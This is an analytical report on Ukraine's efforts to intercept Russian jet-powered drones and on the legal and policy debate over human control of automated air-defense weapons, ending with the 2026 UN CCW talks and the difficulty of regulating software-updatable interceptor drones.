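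A slower interceptor can still hit a jet by meeting it from the front, but that leaves almost no time. If a Geran-5 flying at 600 km/h and an interceptor flying at 400 km/h approach head-on, they cover the last kilometer in 3.6 seconds. Zirka's camera can recognize a drone from up to a kilometer away, and its operator then has to confirm the target before the software takes over. If confirming takes two seconds, the software has 1.6 seconds left to steer. Waiting for the operator could therefore cause a miss, unlike in most of Ukraine's drone defense.

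Crews could confirm the target earlier, from radar, because almost nothing else flies like a Shahed at 185 km/h. A radar track at 600 km/h is weaker proof that the target is Russian, because it could also be one of the Ukrainian F-16s or Mirages that hunt the same drones. Those jets had shot down well over 2,500 Gerans and similar drones by July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026).

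A Zirka shot down a Geran-5 at a height of 3,500 meters. The interceptor reached only about 400 km/h, so either the Geran was flying well below its top speed or the crew had positioned the interceptor ahead of it. The crew belongs to Darknode, the same battalion as Varshava, who in March wanted more pilots before discussing automation.

### Whether automation has kept up

Ukraine now stops a larger share of jet-powered drones than it did at the end of the summer, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to automation.

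The figures come from Ukrainian officials, as reported in several sources. *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* (Antena 3), a Romanian report based on Euronews, repeats rates from the Institute for the Study of War for September and October. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) gives a rate for all of October. *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (Defence24, 2026) covers one day in early November. *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* (UA.News) and *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (UA.News, 2026) cover the end of that month.

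| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share stopped | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early September | Not given | About 60% | Antena 3 |
| October | Not given | About two-thirds | Katola |
| 14 to 24 October | Not given | About 74% | Antena 3 |
| 3 November, daytime | 74 | 76% | Defence24 |
| 22 to 28 November | 1,126 | 77% | UA.News |
| Night of 28 November | 93 | 59% | UA.News |
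| All of November | 2,809 | 73% | Owl Insight |

The 59 percent is an early count from a morning when some drones were still in the air. The October figures are hard to reconcile. In late October, the General Staff also said that Ukraine was intercepting nearly 60 percent of Geran-4s (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). That figure may leave out slower jet models that are easier to hit. Even so, the interception rate appears to have risen from about 60 percent in early September to the low or mid 70s in November.

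It has not made up for the arrival of jet-powered drones. If Ukraine stopped 95 percent of the 7,500 drones launched in May, about 375 got past. In November Russia launched fewer drones, but Owl Insight counted 1,137 that got past, about as many as in October 2025, before most of the new interceptors existed. Jets made up 44 percent of November's launches and two-thirds of the drones that got past.

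Nobody has published how many of the jets fell to self-steering interceptors, hand-flown ones, turrets, missiles or fighters. Defence24 says better use of interceptor drones is the most likely reason for the improvement, but notes that Ukraine has not explained it. In late November, Katola listed six methods that Ukraine had shown within 13 days, including a laser, a ground robot and an F-16's cannon.

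Many of the fastest interceptors depend on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network, and American restrictions interfered with their use from 14 to 24 October. The share of jets that Ukraine stopped fell from 77 to about 74 percent. The military intelligence operator told 24 Канал that his crew could not catch jets while the restrictions applied. An interceptor that flew itself to the target would have needed the satellite link much less, so at least some interceptions of jets must still have relied on a remote pilot. The drop was small, though, and other weapons may have stopped many of the jets.

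Interceptor speed and production seem to be holding Ukraine back more than software. Brave1's head, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, said in UA.News' *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones* that by October the country was using seven types of interceptor against jet-powered Shaheds, and 22 teams were developing fast interceptors. The government had ordered well over a thousand of these interceptors. Against nearly 3,000 jet drones a month, and with some interceptors missing their targets, that is a few weeks' supply at most. Hrytsenyuk said it had taken half a year to scale up production of interceptors for the older Shaheds.

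Some of the new interceptors have jet engines too. The first, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on 21 August. Another Ukrainian company, F-Drones, plans to add AI guidance to a jet interceptor that it hopes to build for about $7,000, according to Antena 3. Other fast interceptors cost an estimated $20,000 to $70,000. Russia may already be moving ahead again. Its newest jet-powered drone could reach 1,000 km/h, according to *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (Mukhina, 2026), and a Ukrainian lawmaker argued that stopping it will take missiles as well as interceptor drones.

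## Did human approval amount to control? The dispute and the rules

A person seems to have approved the shot in most engagements since 2022 for which there is any evidence. People who accept this still disagree about whether that person was in control.

Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", the idea that a person should have a real, not just nominal, say in each use of force. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the phrase to the campaign group Article 36, which introduced it in 2013. The phrase has no settled meaning, and *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* calls it problematic because people interpret it so differently. That paper's subtitle raises "meaningful human certification" as an alternative. At UN talks in 2025, Austria suggested that something close to meaningful human control was already law, and the United States disagreed, according to Reaching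 Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

### The case for supervised automatic fire

For decades, navies have had guns that can fire by themselves, mostly at missiles. Some military writers consider these guns both necessary and acceptable. People decide when to switch the gun on and what it may shoot at, and someone can stop it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites ship self-defense as a case where keeping a human in the loop can make a weapon less effective. It adds that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts people from other ways of making a weapon safe.

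After Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 2003, US Army crews needed specific authorization from Air Force controllers before engaging, according to Bode and Watts. Hawley, the Army psychologist, wrote that this requirement "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to ask.

The 2003 shootdowns are also the hardest facts for this side to explain, because people had set Patriot's limits and were supervising it. This side can answer that the criteria were too broad and the crews badly trained, and that an army can fix both. It has a weaker answer to the more recent evidence. If crews handled most of the salvos since 2022 while approving their own shots, automatic fire is necessary less often than the argument implies.

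### Bode and Watts: control that means less and less

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defense systems and studied five shootdowns of airliners and friendly jets. They concluded that human control had become "meaningless" in two ways. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and as militaries automated one task after another, people came to accept less human involvement as "control".

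Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining role as minimal but impossibly complex, because the operator has seconds to judge whether the software is wrong without having followed how it produced its answer. They consider air defense a precedent that nobody openly debated and that has already led militaries to accept a smaller role for people, whereas diplomats tend to treat it as a harmless exception.

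They argue that real control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, to know what else is happening in the area, and to be able to question the system's output and abort. USS Gettysburg's crew did not meet the first requirement in 2024, because the watch did not know that its friend-or-foe equipment was failing.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1, a short-range missile system mounted on a vehicle, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases housing US troops, and it expected retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, the air defense network had repeatedly warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles. The operator tried to get permission to fire, but jamming or heavy communications traffic blocked the request, and he had about ten seconds to decide.

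Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If they are right, a person chose to fire, and his judgment did not protect the airliner because he had no information about civilian air traffic and no one to ask. The same reasoning suggests that an automatic mode restricted to cruise missiles would have spared the airliner. The Tor-M1's automatic mode, however, reportedly attacks anything that does not identify itself as friendly, so it might have fired too.

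The USS Vincennes is also a difficult case for their theory, because the ship's computer was right and the crew ignored it. (They write that the ship's instruments showed the airliner descending, but the instruments showed it climbing.) They answer that operators who don't properly understand a system may trust it either too little or too much. That is plausible, though it makes the theory harder to disprove.

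All five cases are failures, chosen partly because investigators reveal far more about operators after a disaster than militaries do after a success. The cases are good evidence of how control breaks down, but not of how often. The American F-15E crews of April 2024 checked their targets with a camera before firing, so at least some operators in a highly automated defense evidently had time to think.

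Bode and Watts and War on the Rocks both accept that a person who approves a shot may control very little. War on the Rocks infers that safety has to come from somewhere else, while Bode and Watts want international law to forbid weapons that leave the operator in that position. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) is closer to Bode and Watts, and warns that it could be disastrous to assume that any human near the loop can oversee a complex system.

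### The case that speed has been overrated

Nobody seems to have argued at length that the debate pays too much attention to speed, but several people have made parts of that argument. Mitchell, the US air defense officer, credited Israel's success in April 2024 largely to warning, distance and allies. In the Gulf, the defenders nearly used up their known prewar interceptor stocks within about a month. A former European air defense officer quoted by Bode and Watts said that shooting down a hostile aircraft is easy and that the challenge is identifying it.

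Some engagements challenge this view because seconds did matter. A Patriot operator in Kyiv had "maybe one second to think", and USS Gravely's gun had about six seconds before impact. The reply is that earlier events had left so little time. The missile had already passed Gravely's outer defenses, and slightly earlier detection could have given captains in the Red Sea as much extra time as automatic fire.

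Defenders of automatic fire would say that a ship can't count on detecting every missile early, and that a single missile can sink it. Bode and Watts would object to treating identification as a separate problem from control, because an operator who can't tell what is on the screen does not have control.

These arguments are partly about different engagements. Devitt (2023) argues that judgments about meaningful human control must consider the time scale on which a system operates. A captain who has six seconds to respond needs to have made the important decisions beforehand, but an operator tracking a Shahed for 20 minutes can't cite lack of time as a reason not to deliberate during the engagement.

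### Displays, time limits and records

Better displays and training are the least controversial remedies. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), calls for states to provide understandable interfaces, train operators in the limits of their weapons and reduce automation bias. But Bode and Watts say training is "not a panacea", and Hawley reached a similar conclusion about Patriot.

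Limits on where and how long a weapon may run automatically help even when nobody can check anything during the attack. Suppose a ship's rule for automatic fire would also match certain friendly aircraft, and one of these flies into range every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one comes within range is 33 percent if the crew leaves the automatic mode on for four hours, and about 2.5 percent if they leave it on for 15 minutes. But it is hard to know when those 15 minutes should be, and USS Stark's gun was on standby when the missiles hit.

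A cap on the number of engagements has a similar tradeoff. If the gun has to stop after two targets until someone renews its permission, a badly written rule can cause it to shoot down at most two friendly aircraft. But against a salvo of six missiles, the gun would stop with four still coming.

Records would show who decided, which is often impossible to establish now. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. Bode and Watts want states to disclose their operating practices. A useful log would include the firing mode, the rule in force and who wrote it, the label on the operator's screen, and how long the operator took to approve.

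Even if a complete log showed that an officer approved all 500 proposed launches, the officer may have been pressing the button without thinking, or all 500 targets may have been missiles. A better test would be to slip false tracks into exercises and count how many the officer rejects.

The UN draft calls only for internal investigations of incidents that may violate the law of war. It does not require militaries to log every engagement or publish the results. Militaries have a good reason for secrecy, since an enemy who learned the rule for automatic fire could design an attack to avoid triggering it.

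### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Close-in guns such as Phalanx meet this definition, at least in some modes, but a missile that only locks on to a target someone has already chosen does not.

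The ICRC is concerned that militaries will give weapons in cities, and weapons used against more kinds of target, the same freedom to fire as anti-missile guns. The guns themselves have never been its main worry. Defense One (2021), reporting a speech by Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, gave Phalanx as an example of the extremely limited use of such weapons. Elsewhere the ICRC says that anti-missile systems on warships generally operate in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects.

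The proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and tanks. Users would also have to limit the area, duration and number of engagements, keep the weapon away from civilians, and supervise it as far as feasible.

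Defensive weapons get no general exemption from the rules on attacks, because the law of war counts violence against an adversary as an attack "whether in offence or in defence". The ICRC argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, an officer who enables automatic fire from midnight to 4 a.m. must judge at midnight whether every shot the weapon might fire would be lawful.

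An incoming missile is an easy case in one respect, since it is always a military object. The restriction on use where civilians are present is harder to apply. A gun on a warship in open water can comply, but a battery defending Kyiv or Tel Aviv has civilians all around it, and the ICRC's list of restrictions contains no exception for cities. A treaty would have to specify whether civilians count as present when an interception happens several kilometers above a city.

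These rules are also meant to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, not a military's own pilots. Limits on where and for how long a system can operate might have protected the aircrews whom Patriot shot down in 2003, but only as a side effect.

### Defensive weapons at the UN

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch chair of the expert group, listed controversial points, including whether to cover existing defensive systems. The December 2025 draft covered any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, but allowed for some types to be excluded later.

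The experts adopted a final text by consensus in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair said before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A gun that can select and fire at targets by itself is therefore covered even if its only purpose is to protect a ship.

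The word "lethal" could also have excluded anti-missile guns from the definition, because they destroy objects rather than people. But the December draft stated that a weapon still counts if it can be used without killing anyone. A transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that in the final week, South Korea suggested adding "lethal force" to the main definition, while New Zealand warned that this could narrow it too much.

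Delegates also argued over weapons whose targets a person has already picked. Ireland feared a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. The chair answered that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class and let the system choose within it, the weapon counts as autonomous. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction between marking twelve tracks and enabling fire at all Shaheds.

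Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The December draft would have states limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and be able to deactivate it in time. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the final text as requiring constant direct human control, or as ruling out automatic self-protection within limits a person had authorized. Phalanx could probably operate under such rules much as it does now.

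The agreement contained less than some countries wanted. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

### What the review conference decided

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). They got a two-year mandate to "develop" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia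 opposed binding rules.

The experts will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" and saying a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

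Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Ukraine is also developing interceptor drones that would be among the hardest weapons to classify under a protocol.

### Why an interceptor drone is harder to regulate than a gun

A ship's gun meets many of the proposed limits simply because of how it is built, but whether a drone meets them depends on both its software and its operators.

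| Proposed limit | Phalanx on a warship | Self-steering interceptor drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of target | Fast objects approaching the ship | Whatever its software can recognize |
| Area | About a mile around the ship | Possibly tens of kilometers |
| Number of engagements | As many as 1,550 rounds allow | Usually one per drone, but an operator may launch many |
| Civilians nearby | Usually few at sea | Often many, in the towns below |
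| Human intervention | A control panel on board | A radio link that may fail |

A gun that reaches one nautical mile covers about 11 square kilometers. A drone that flies for ten minutes at 250 km/h could attack anywhere within about 42 km of its launcher, an area of roughly 5,500 square kilometers, or 500 times as much.

The operator of a MaXon drone chooses a radar track before the drone attacks it, so the drone would not count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition when crews use it that way. Updates could change this without changing how the drone looks from the outside. If an update let it attack any Shahed it found in a given sector, it would be autonomous, though its targets would still be military by nature. A further update could train the camera software to recognize trucks. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to target soldiers' utility trucks could easily strike similar ones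 carrying fleeing civilians.

That last update would have made the interceptor something close to a loitering munition, which waits in the air before diving onto a target. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that crews usually approve attacks by loitering munitions, but that some of the weapons seem able to strike without approval.

If autonomous weapons were defined by purpose, a manufacturer could escape the rules by calling an attack drone an interceptor. The UN group avoided this by defining them by capability, but a software update can change what a drone is capable of. If the definition counts only the installed software, each update could change whether a drone qualifies as an autonomous weapon. Also counting what a future update might allow could extend the definition to almost any armed drone with a camera.

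The ICRC wants states to repeat the legal review of a weapon whenever a change affects how it selects or engages targets. That is manageable for a gun that a navy upgrades every few years, but much harder for a drone whose makers may rewrite its software every few weeks to keep up with new Russian tactics.

A rule could instead restrict where the drone may attack. If its software blocked attacks on anything less than 50 meters above the ground, the drone could not hit a truck but could still hit most Shaheds, which seldom fly below 100 meters until they dive. But it could also hit a helicopter, and anyone able to update the software could remove the restriction.
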